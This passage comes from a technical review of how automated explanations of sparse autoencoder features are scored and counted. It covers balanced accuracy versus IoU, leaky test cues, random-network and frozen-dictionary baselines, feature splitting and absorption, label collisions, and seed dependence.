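In the "stop" example, random non-activating texts rarely exposed an explanation that was too broad. A broad explanation can even finish far ahead of a narrow one that is just as accurate. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 passages. A narrow explanation fits only 50 of those 100 and nothing else. A broad one fits all 100, plus another 100 on which the feature is silent. If the scorer applies each explanation literally, their balanced accuracies are

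$$\text{narrow: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{50}{100}+\frac{99{,}900}{99{,}900}\right) = 75\% \qquad \text{broad: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{100}{100}+\frac{99{,}800}{99{,}900}\right) = 99.95\%$$

Half of the passages that fit the broad explanation never activate the feature, but this lowers its balanced accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Intersection over union (IoU) gives a fairer comparison. It divides the number of passages that both fit the explanation and activate the feature by the number that do either, and both explanations score 50%. A pipeline that keeps the explanation with the highest balanced accuracy will therefore tend to keep broad ones, and a labeler who sees only the broad explanation may choose the wrong category.

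*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two such explanations on Neuronpedia. One mentioned web development instructions, but the feature responds to material about the Dart programming language, and it never activated on texts that a language model wrote to fit the explanation. The other explanation was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature activates on the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to show the paper's own method at its best, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

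One remedy is to make the test harder. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) replaced random texts with close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For the feature that fires on "don't stop" and "won't stop", good close negatives would include "bus stop". They also replaced single-phrase explanations with ones made of several components, which suit features with several meanings, and used a tree-based explainer to refine them over repeated rounds. They report that both changes improved explanation quality, and that close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

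Close negatives can also make a test too harsh. If "stop" almost never appeared in real text without "don't" or "won't" before it, the explanation "the word 'stop'" would be nearly right in practice, but it would still score 50% on a test whose negatives all mentioned bus stops. A score on close negatives measures how well an explanation excludes similar text, rather than how often it is wrong in ordinary text.

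A small experiment posted on a forum shows how far scores can fall under different test conditions. In *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 40 features of Google's Gemma 3 27B from each feature's five strongest examples. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance when the labels were tested on the next ten examples, mixed with texts that activate other features. The author attributes this to differences between the top five examples and the rest. For one feature, the three strongest examples concerned the online shop Redbubble, the fourth looked like a honey seller's FAQ, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. This explanation is plausible, but the unusual kind of negative text may also have lowered the scores. A fault in the setup is possible too, since the experiment covered only 40 features and its scores were far below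 those of other studies.

### Explanations damaged on purpose

Another way to test a score is to deliberately worsen a correct explanation and see whether the score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Explanation | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
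|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Checking a label by looking through a feature's top examples means computing the first of these measures, which can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". The second can't distinguish "pet" from "cat", and only IoU identifies "pet" as the correct label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests and ran them on vision and language models. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of a concept's correct labels, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The extra labels test adds incorrect labels, which imitates an explanation that is too general. A usable metric should give a lower score in both tests. Five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two shares in the table)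 and the area under the precision-recall curve. A metric that passes may still have other faults.

The metrics that fail include AUROC, which surprisal and embedding scoring use, and correlation on a mix of top-activating and random texts, which is the usual form of simulation scoring. Correlation itself passes, so the sampling causes the second failure. In the example with 100,000 passages, if the feature is treated as either on or off, its correlation with the broad explanation is 0.71 over the whole set. But a test with 50 activating passages and 50 random ones has about a 95% chance of containing none of the passages that would show the explanation is too broad, and the correlation would then be 1.

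The metrics that pass require more scoring to use properly. A random sample of 1,000 passages would contain one activation of this feature on average, so the scorer must judge tens of thousands of passages to give a stable estimate.

An explanation can also correctly identify which texts activate a feature but be wrong about how strongly they do. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 80 synthetic features that had three levels of activation (high, middle and zero), pairing each correct explanation with one that swapped the high and middle levels. Yes-or-no scores and fuzzing-style scores ranked the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. A score based on coarse levels of strength did so for 67, and the paper's own score, DAME, did so for all 80. With real labels, detection counts a feature as active on safety warnings whether it fires most strongly on them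 or fires weakly on them and most strongly on recipes.

### Test items that give away the answer

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a scorer can sort much of the test data in common use without the explanation, by where the marks fall. Chen examined fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation. As a result, the strongest activation falls on the center token in 91.3% of these passages, and the marks the scorer judges almost always include it. In the non-activating passages, the software picks which tokens to mark with a random number generator, but it resets the generator to the same starting value every time. The marks therefore keep landing on the same positions, and almost never on the center.

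A rule can therefore output "yes" whenever the center token is marked and "no" otherwise. Over 500 random features and 1,001 runs, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in non-activating passages were spread at random instead, the center rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly ahead. A rule that uses only the number of marks avoids this uncertainty and scores 0.969. Non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones have 1.9.

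Delphi's current code has a different giveaway. Every non-activating passage has a mark at position 24, but only 4.3% of activating passages do. Accepting a passage when position 24 has no mark gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(95.7\% + 100\%\right) \approx 98\%$$

Chen also derives a general limit. Let TV (the total variation distance) be the largest difference, over all possible patterns of marks, between how often a pattern occurs in activating passages and how often it occurs in the others. No rule g that uses only the marks can do better than

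$$BA(g) \le \frac{1}{2}(1 + TV)$$

If the software drew the marks for both kinds of passage from the same distribution, TV would be 0 and every such rule would score 50%. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test set with it. Detection avoids the problem because its passages have no marks.

Simulation scoring has a related weakness, because a rule that ignores what the texts say can score higher than GPT-4's simulations. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL neurons list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gets an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. The comparison favors the rule, since Chen found it after looking at the data and GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts.

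These results show that scorers could use the center mark as a cue, but they may not actually do so. A few items in the stored runs help test this because their center mark suggests the wrong answer. For each of three scorers, Chen found 11 activating passages with no mark at the center, and the scorers accepted 9 or 10 of them. They rejected all five non-activating passages that did have a center mark. These items are too few to be conclusive, but they give no sign that the scorers followed the cue.

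Better evidence comes from data without the position cue. Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. Chen then scored 49 features by simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. The average correlation was 0.331 with the true explanations and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them among the features. The best guess based on position alone, with one position for all features, reached 0.015. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.194 with the true explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The drop after shuffling shows that both models were using the explanations.

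Chen then checked whether the cue changes which features look well explained. Chen decided in advance to count the cue as harmful if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages correlated more strongly with the position of the peak than with Jev's scores on the natural windows. The rank correlation was 0.512 with the position cue and 0.732 with the natural-window scores, so this criterion was not met. The scores were lower on natural windows (0.331) than on Neuronpedia's passages (0.478), though the two sets also differ in length and in their mix of texts.

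This is only partly reassuring about rankings, because when Chen ran the same test on artificial rankings, it reliably detected harm only when the position cue made up at least 70% of the mixture, so it could have missed a moderate distortion. The change in score level matters more for category counts, because a pipeline that keeps every explanation above a fixed score, such as 0.8, will keep more features when its test items are easier. Scorers trained on such items are at greater risk. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's passages scored 0.526 on new features, and the same model trained without explanations still scored 0.438.

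### Random networks

Even an explanation that is true of its feature may not describe anything the model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by running the standard pipeline on randomized versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In two versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input, and the other randomized those too. A third version used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model new noise in place of every token, so that no token had a consistent representation.

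Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each dictionary. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. The near-chance control also bears on Chen's finding, because the control's features should have scored well too if scorers had relied mainly on the placement of the marks. This assumes that Heap and colleagues' version of Delphi had similar cues.

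A random network can produce such features because the text it reads already has a sparse structure. Any particular word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input activations x are a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same sparse list z still describes the activations, and a sparse autoencoder can recover z. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy models that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may sharpen it, but they did not determine which effect explains their results.

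Features in the random networks mostly respond to single words, such as "papers", "small" and "tasks", but their explanations can still sound abstract. At layer 20 of one random network, a feature fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its explanation described nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A labeler who saw only the explanation might file the feature under politics or social reasoning.

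Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the networks. Let p be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on a given token in its top examples. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires evenly on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08. In trained networks, the average entropy rises from layer to layer, while in random networks it stays lower and doesn't show the same rise. Some features in trained networks have both high entropy and high explanation scores, which means a single explanation covers the many different words they respond to. Those features are better candidates for learned concepts, although Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction.

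Heap and colleagues argue that a high average explanation score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found what training adds to a model, but they don't claim that the method misses it. The scores do carry some information, since Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoder features score much higher than neurons. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from ones with random weights. Heap and colleagues cite this result and suggest, as a possible explanation, that useful chess concepts, unlike words, don't necessarily appear sparsely in the input.

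The risk of mistaking a word detector for an ability is greatest when a feature has an ambitious name. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that seemed to track reasoning and inserted their characteristic tokens into other text. The tokens alone activated most of the features. They also used a language model to help search for counterexamples, including altered reasoning passages that no longer activated the feature. A detection test with random web text might still have supported the label "reasoning", because these tokens are much more common in reasoning passages than in random ones.

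### Frozen dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder but left the language model, mainly Gemma 2 2B, intact. In the "frozen decoder" version, each feature's direction is random and training doesn't change it. In the "soft-frozen" version, training can change the direction, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. In the "frozen encoder" version, the weights that determine when each feature fires are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

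GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each dictionary and scored the explanations on 50 activating and 50 random passages. For BatchTopK, a widely used design, the average score was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The table compares these two dictionaries on three other measures. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still describing Parisians as French speakers.

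| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The explanation result is less damaging than it first appears. Explanation scores test when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen version trains its encoder freely. Its directions aren't very random either. A direction d with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

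$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where training can choose u to be any direction at right angles to r. That leaves a lot of room for learning. The frozen encoder is the closer equivalent of a random baseline for explanations, and it did much worse: only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even so, with tens of thousands of random features, a few will match any given concept by chance, so a search of a large dictionary for "safety" features is likely to find some.

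The trained dictionaries also kept an advantage over frozen versions on other measures. Across models, layers and designs, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Near ties on such measures may partly reflect how unreliable the measures are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and concluded that two of its metrics should not be used at all and that the others are noisier and worse at separating good dictionaries from bad ones than researchers had assumed.

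Another defense is that features may be meaningful in groups even when individual ones aren't. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by predicting each concept from its five best features together. The trained dictionaries outperformed the best frozen ones by only 3% to 8%. Even if the defense holds, it does little to justify counting labels, because counting assumes that each feature is meaningful on its own.

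A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well and still miss many features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found a similar problem in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, where a dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of what lay outside one dominant direction. If dictionaries trained on real activations behave like those trained on artificial ones, rare concepts such as requests for help with poisons may have no feature, however well the explanations of the other features score.

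Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and explicitly not as a verdict against the method.

### What to report beside a score

Chen proposes printing two controls next to every score: the best result that any rule can get on the same items without the explanation, and the scorer's own result with shuffled explanations. A score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it beats the rule and shuffling lowers it to the rule's level or below. In Chen's own measurements, the scores in the first three rows below do not beat the rule.

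| Test and scorer | Score | Best rule without the explanation | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing on Neuronpedia's runs, stored scorers | 0.838 | 0.979 | not measured |
| Simulation on OpenAI's neurons, GPT-4 | 0.160 | 0.227 | not measured |
| Simulation on OpenAI's neurons, Jev | 0.197 | 0.227 | 0.017 |
| Simulation on natural windows, Jev | 0.331 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Simulation on natural windows, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

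The third row shows why both controls are necessary. Jev's score drops sharply when the explanations are shuffled, so Jev was using them, but a rule that ignores them scores higher on the same items. The score is therefore a poor measure of how good the explanations are.

Neither control would have caught the "Stark" feature, because a scorer can correctly apply an explanation even when the feature comes from a random network. Catching it requires a third number, the average score from the same pipeline on a copy of the model with randomized weights. Heap and colleagues recommend this as a routine baseline. It requires training another dictionary, but a sample of 100 features is enough for a rough average.

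To draw conclusions about categories, researchers should also sort the random copy's features into the same taxonomy. Suppose the imaginary model B has 18 "Safety" features and its randomized copy has 10, all of them detectors for words such as "warning" and "danger". Then the count of 18 is weak evidence that model B learned anything about safety, even if every explanation is accurate. Comparisons that use crosscoders need their own baselines, because Korznikov and colleagues didn't test crosscoders or claim that the gaps they measured would be the same there.

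## Features with several meanings and labels shared by many features

The number of features in a category equals the number of concepts in it only if features and concepts match one to one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* breaks this match into two requirements: every feature represents one concept, and every concept has one feature. Both depend on the size of the dictionary. If it has fewer features than the model has concepts, some concepts have no feature or share one. If it has more, some features never fire or several represent the same concept. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts, so researchers can't choose a dictionary size that matches.

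### One feature, several meanings

A polysemantic feature fires on several unrelated kinds of text. Most pipelines give each feature one category, so they count one of its meanings and omit the others. Suppose a feature fires mostly on cake recipes but also on requests for poison. If the examples given to the explainer are mostly recipes, the pipeline puts the feature under "Cooking" and leaves it out of "Safety". If they are mostly requests for poison, the pipeline puts it under "Safety", even though it usually fires on recipes.

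Explanations predict activation slightly less well for the features that account for most of a dictionary's activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* covers more than 600 autoencoders. In its test, a language model ranks three texts by how strongly they activate a feature, given only the feature's explanation. Guessing would get the order right 17% of the time. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Two of the seven autoencoder designs showed no significant gap.

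SAGE and the method by Ma and colleagues keep several explanations or components per feature. A researcher could use such methods to divide a feature among categories. For example, if 70% of a feature's activation falls on cakes and 30% on poison, the feature would add 0.7 to "Cooking" and 0.3 to "Safety".

A feature can also combine meanings that occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with colored shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colors and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favors the nine combined features because it rewards sparsity. If a taxonomy has the categories "Color" and "Shape", three of the small dictionary's features belong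 in each, but each of the nine combined features fits both categories equally well.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is incomplete. Still, a labeler could file the Einstein feature under "History" or "People" as reasonably as under "Science".

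### One concept, several features

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The number of features in a "Coding" category would rise from one to three, although the model hasn't changed.

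Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider such splits a problem for interpretation, because both features are easy to identify and the distinction may be useful. To detect splits, they train a classifier for the concept on its best k features, then add one more. If the F1 score rises by more than 0.03, they treat the extra feature as part of the split.

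Like labeling errors, splitting distorts a comparison between models mainly when it affects one model more than the other. This would happen, for example, if only household warnings split and the imaginary model B had more of them.

Several features can also have nearly the same direction while firing in different places. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls this sharding. In one dictionary for Pythia 160M, a feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first fired 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only seven times. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations made "aim" more likely as the next word. Labels based on the triggering text would differ, while labels based on the output might be the same.

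### Features with unexplained exceptions

In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire on some cases it should cover, and a more specific feature represents the general property in those cases. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma feature that appears to fire on tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A separate feature fires on "short", and its direction includes a component for starting with "s". When they removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. So the model was using the "short" feature to represent the spelling as well as the word.

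The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the token "short" contains two concepts, "starts with s" and "short", each with strength 1 and with directions at right angles. Two separate features have a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activations with a strength of

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$$

Penalizing an autoencoder's total activation therefore favors the combined feature. Allowing a fixed number of active features favors it too, because the combined feature takes up one of them instead of two. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for both designs in *C²R*, using a model with two features. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

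Absorption can make the number of features in a category misleading without changing it. Suppose a feature for dangerous requests does not activate on requests about poison because a "poison" feature has absorbed them. The labeler puts the "poison" feature under "Chemistry". "Safety" still has one feature, as it would without absorption, but that feature no longer covers requests about poison, which are among the most important cases.

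A feature's explanation may not reveal that the feature misses some words it should fire on. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, Kim and colleagues describe one feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that fires only on "state". The explanations "words beginning with 'sta'" and "references to 'state'" fit every example of their respective features, so each looks right alone. Readers will notice that the first feature should also have fired on "state" only if they read the two explanations together.

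Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting, because the boundary between the two features is arbitrary. A labeler who sees the features separately might put one under "Spelling" and the other under "Government". One spelling pattern would then add a feature to each category, and the feature under "Government" might have little to do with government.

Such pairs seemed rare, since three experts using the DECODE tool ended up with 18 to 57 affected features out of 16,384. But by default the tool only offers pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, and absorption can occur at much lower similarity. The "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that Chanin and colleagues' classifier learned for "starts with s".

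Jin and colleagues propose a training penalty, based on each feature's activations across a batch of texts, to discourage both splitting and absorption. Suppose a concept appears with strength 1 in four texts. If one feature covers all four, the penalty is √4 = 2. If two features cover two texts each, it is √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. The usual sparsity penalty is 4 in both cases, so it doesn't favor the single feature. The new penalty applies only to features with similar directions, to avoid merging unrelated concepts. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Their theoretical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

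### One label, many features

Descriptive collision occurs when several features have the same label. It can happen even if every feature has a single clear meaning and every label is true. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured it in 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had labeled these features by hand for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Rager and colleagues. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features.

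McCann also calculated how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Picking one of N features at random takes log₂ N bits of information to identify. If a label a covers n_a features, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n_a bits to find the right one. The information the labels provide is therefore

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Suppose eight features have four labels, which cover 4, 2, 1 and 1 of them. Identifying one feature of eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The uncertainty that remains after reading the label is, on average,

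$$\frac{4}{8}\log_2 4 + \frac{2}{8}\log_2 2 + \frac{1}{8}\log_2 1 + \frac{1}{8}\log_2 1 = 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0 = 1.25$$

so the labels provide 1.75 of the 3 bits. For the 722 features, McCann found 6.65 of 9.50 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits amount to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

McCann describes 470 labeled features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate removed. That makes 746, but the analysis includes only 722, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 24 missing features can't change the result much. If each had a unique label, the proportion of features that share a label would fall to 79.5%. If each repeated a different label that now occurs only once, the proportion would rise to 85.9%.

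It is much less certain how far the result applies to other dictionaries. Marks and colleagues labeled features from circuits, the parts of a model involved in a particular task, and studied only a few tasks, mainly grammatical ones. Features that help a model match verbs to plural subjects will naturally get labels such as "plural nouns". The 15 most common labels all concern noun types, verb forms or the words "he" and "she", and they cover 45% of the sample. A random sample of features from a whole dictionary would presumably cover many more topics.

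The sample also mixes features from different dictionaries. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 places in the two models, while a count by category usually covers one place in one model. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. Some labels still repeat within a single layer. All ten features labeled "she" come from the same place, as do all nine labeled "he".

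McCann expects features to share labels even more often when the labels are machine-written, but didn't test this. Exact repeats may instead be rarer, because automatic explanations are often longer than the three-word average in this sample. But exact matching misses near-repeats, since it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels.

A more basic objection to treating collision as a fault is that sorting is supposed to put many features under one heading. A taxonomy with eight categories can provide at most 3 bits of information about a feature, and the category "Safety" isn't meant to identify a particular one. A shared label matters for a category count if the features represent the same thing, so that the count exaggerates the number of concepts, or if the label omits a difference that would have put them in different categories.

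The notes attached to the labels suggest that the labels often leave out information. According to the notes, some "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages. Seventy features have a note, and 39 of the notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". A pipeline that passes only the label to the next step loses this information, just as the label "safety warnings" left out the household products mentioned in the explanation of feature 20,417.

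### Discrimination scoring

Detection scores don't reveal when several features share a label. McCann proves that if two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test texts, they get the same score. Exact overlap should be rare within one dictionary, because merging two such features could reduce the autoencoder's sparsity penalty. But features that overlap heavily can still all score high with the same vague label.

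McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which tests whether an explanation distinguishes a feature from its neighbors. For a feature f, the procedure first picks the k features whose firing overlaps most with f's. For each neighbor g, it then samples pairs of texts. One text, t⁺, activates f but not g, and the other, t⁻, activates g but not f. A language model reads f's explanation E and estimates the probability J that f fires on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which it gives t⁺ the higher probability:

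$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_g P\big(J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\big)$$

An explanation that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, the model makes 64 judgments per feature.

The score could show when an explanation of the "sta" feature fails to distinguish it from the "state" feature. With "state" as the neighbor, t⁺ might contain "station" and t⁻ "state". The explanation "words beginning with 'sta'" fits both, so it gives the model no basis for choosing between them, and the score is about 0.5. Adding "except 'state'" would raise it to 1. When "state" is the feature being explained and "sta" is the neighbor, "references to 'state'" already scores 1, because it excludes "station".

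McCann's way of choosing neighbors would probably miss this pair, though, because it looks for features that fire together, and these two fire on different words. McCann also mentions choosing neighbors by the similarity of their directions, which has a better chance of finding features that split or shard a concept. The paper doesn't apply discrimination scoring to any features, so how well it works in practice is unknown.

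McCann's less compute-intensive correction divides each detection score by the number of features with the same label. This is too harsh a measure of quality, because a correct label shared by 101 plural-noun features would lose 99% of its score. But the same division is useful for counting. If each feature counts as 1 divided by the number of features with its label, the total is the number of distinct labels, which is 235 for the 722 features.

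### Different seeds, sizes and training data

Even the list of features depends on how researchers trained the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

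In Pythia 160M, two seeds shared 42% of 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared 30% of about 131,000 features. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other dictionaries.

This matters a lot if researchers compare two models by training a separate dictionary on each. Even if the models were identical copies of Pythia, 58% of the features in one dictionary would appear to be missing from the other by this criterion. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because both models share one dictionary, but training it again could still produce a different dictionary.

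Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87. On average, though, features that recurred in more dictionaries had better scores.

Changing the dictionary's size has a similar effect. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, and 657 features of the larger one (43%), including one that fires on "make sure", had no close match in the smaller. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so they represent information that it lacked. The larger dictionary's other features mostly represent the same information as the smaller one's in a different way. A larger dictionary can therefore have more "Safety" features because it covers new concepts, splits old ones, or both. Leask and colleagues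 conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data, even when the usual quality measures barely change. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one design came fairly close to the reference on reconstruction, but only 2% of its features matched. With 50 million, 29% matched. Explanation scores didn't improve consistently with more data, so they can't be used to tell that the features are still changing.

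| Study | Model | What differed | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | Size (1,536 against 768) | 57% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Data (5 million tokens against 500 million) | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Data (50 million tokens against 500 million) | 29% |

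The figure from Leask and colleagues uses a looser criterion, since it compares only decoder directions and lets several features match the same one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more reassuring results on seed dependence. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and also used the looser criterion to judge whether a feature reappeared in another run. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

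The unstable features contributed much less to the model. Removing them did less damage to both reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. They also tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions differed. Similarly, any movement on a map can be described using north and east, or using northeast and northwest. If training doesn't favor one pair, the result depends on the random seed. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues confined 20 of 100 known directions to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time.

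A comparison of autoencoder designs shows that researchers can reduce dependence on the random seed, sometimes with a tradeoff. Older autoencoders with a simple penalty on total activation had fewer than 1% unstable features but explained less of the variance than most newer ones. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features in the main design were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Repeating the training also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a randomized one, because few of the randomized model's features recurred. Explanation scores often fail to make this distinction.

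None of these studies sorted its dictionaries into categories, so they don't show how much a category count varies between runs. The count may vary less than the features do, since two runs could divide the same region differently but both produce about 20 features for spelling. But a count of spelling features probably depends more on the seed than a count of features for phrases. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones.

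### When to count and when to weight

A plain count gives every feature the same importance, but features differ greatly in how much they are active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures a feature's dominance, which is its average share of the total activation on a token:

$$\rho_i = E_x\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}\right]$$

In the median dictionary, the ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of activation, but in a dictionary of 16,384 features they would make up 0.06% of a plain count of features. Adding up the dominance (share of activation) of every feature in a category gives the category's share.

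Clean splitting has little effect on this share. If a base64 feature splits into three that fire on separate tokens at the same strength, the count triples but the share stays the same. Weighting also reduces the influence of the seed, because unstable features fire less often. In the dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features.

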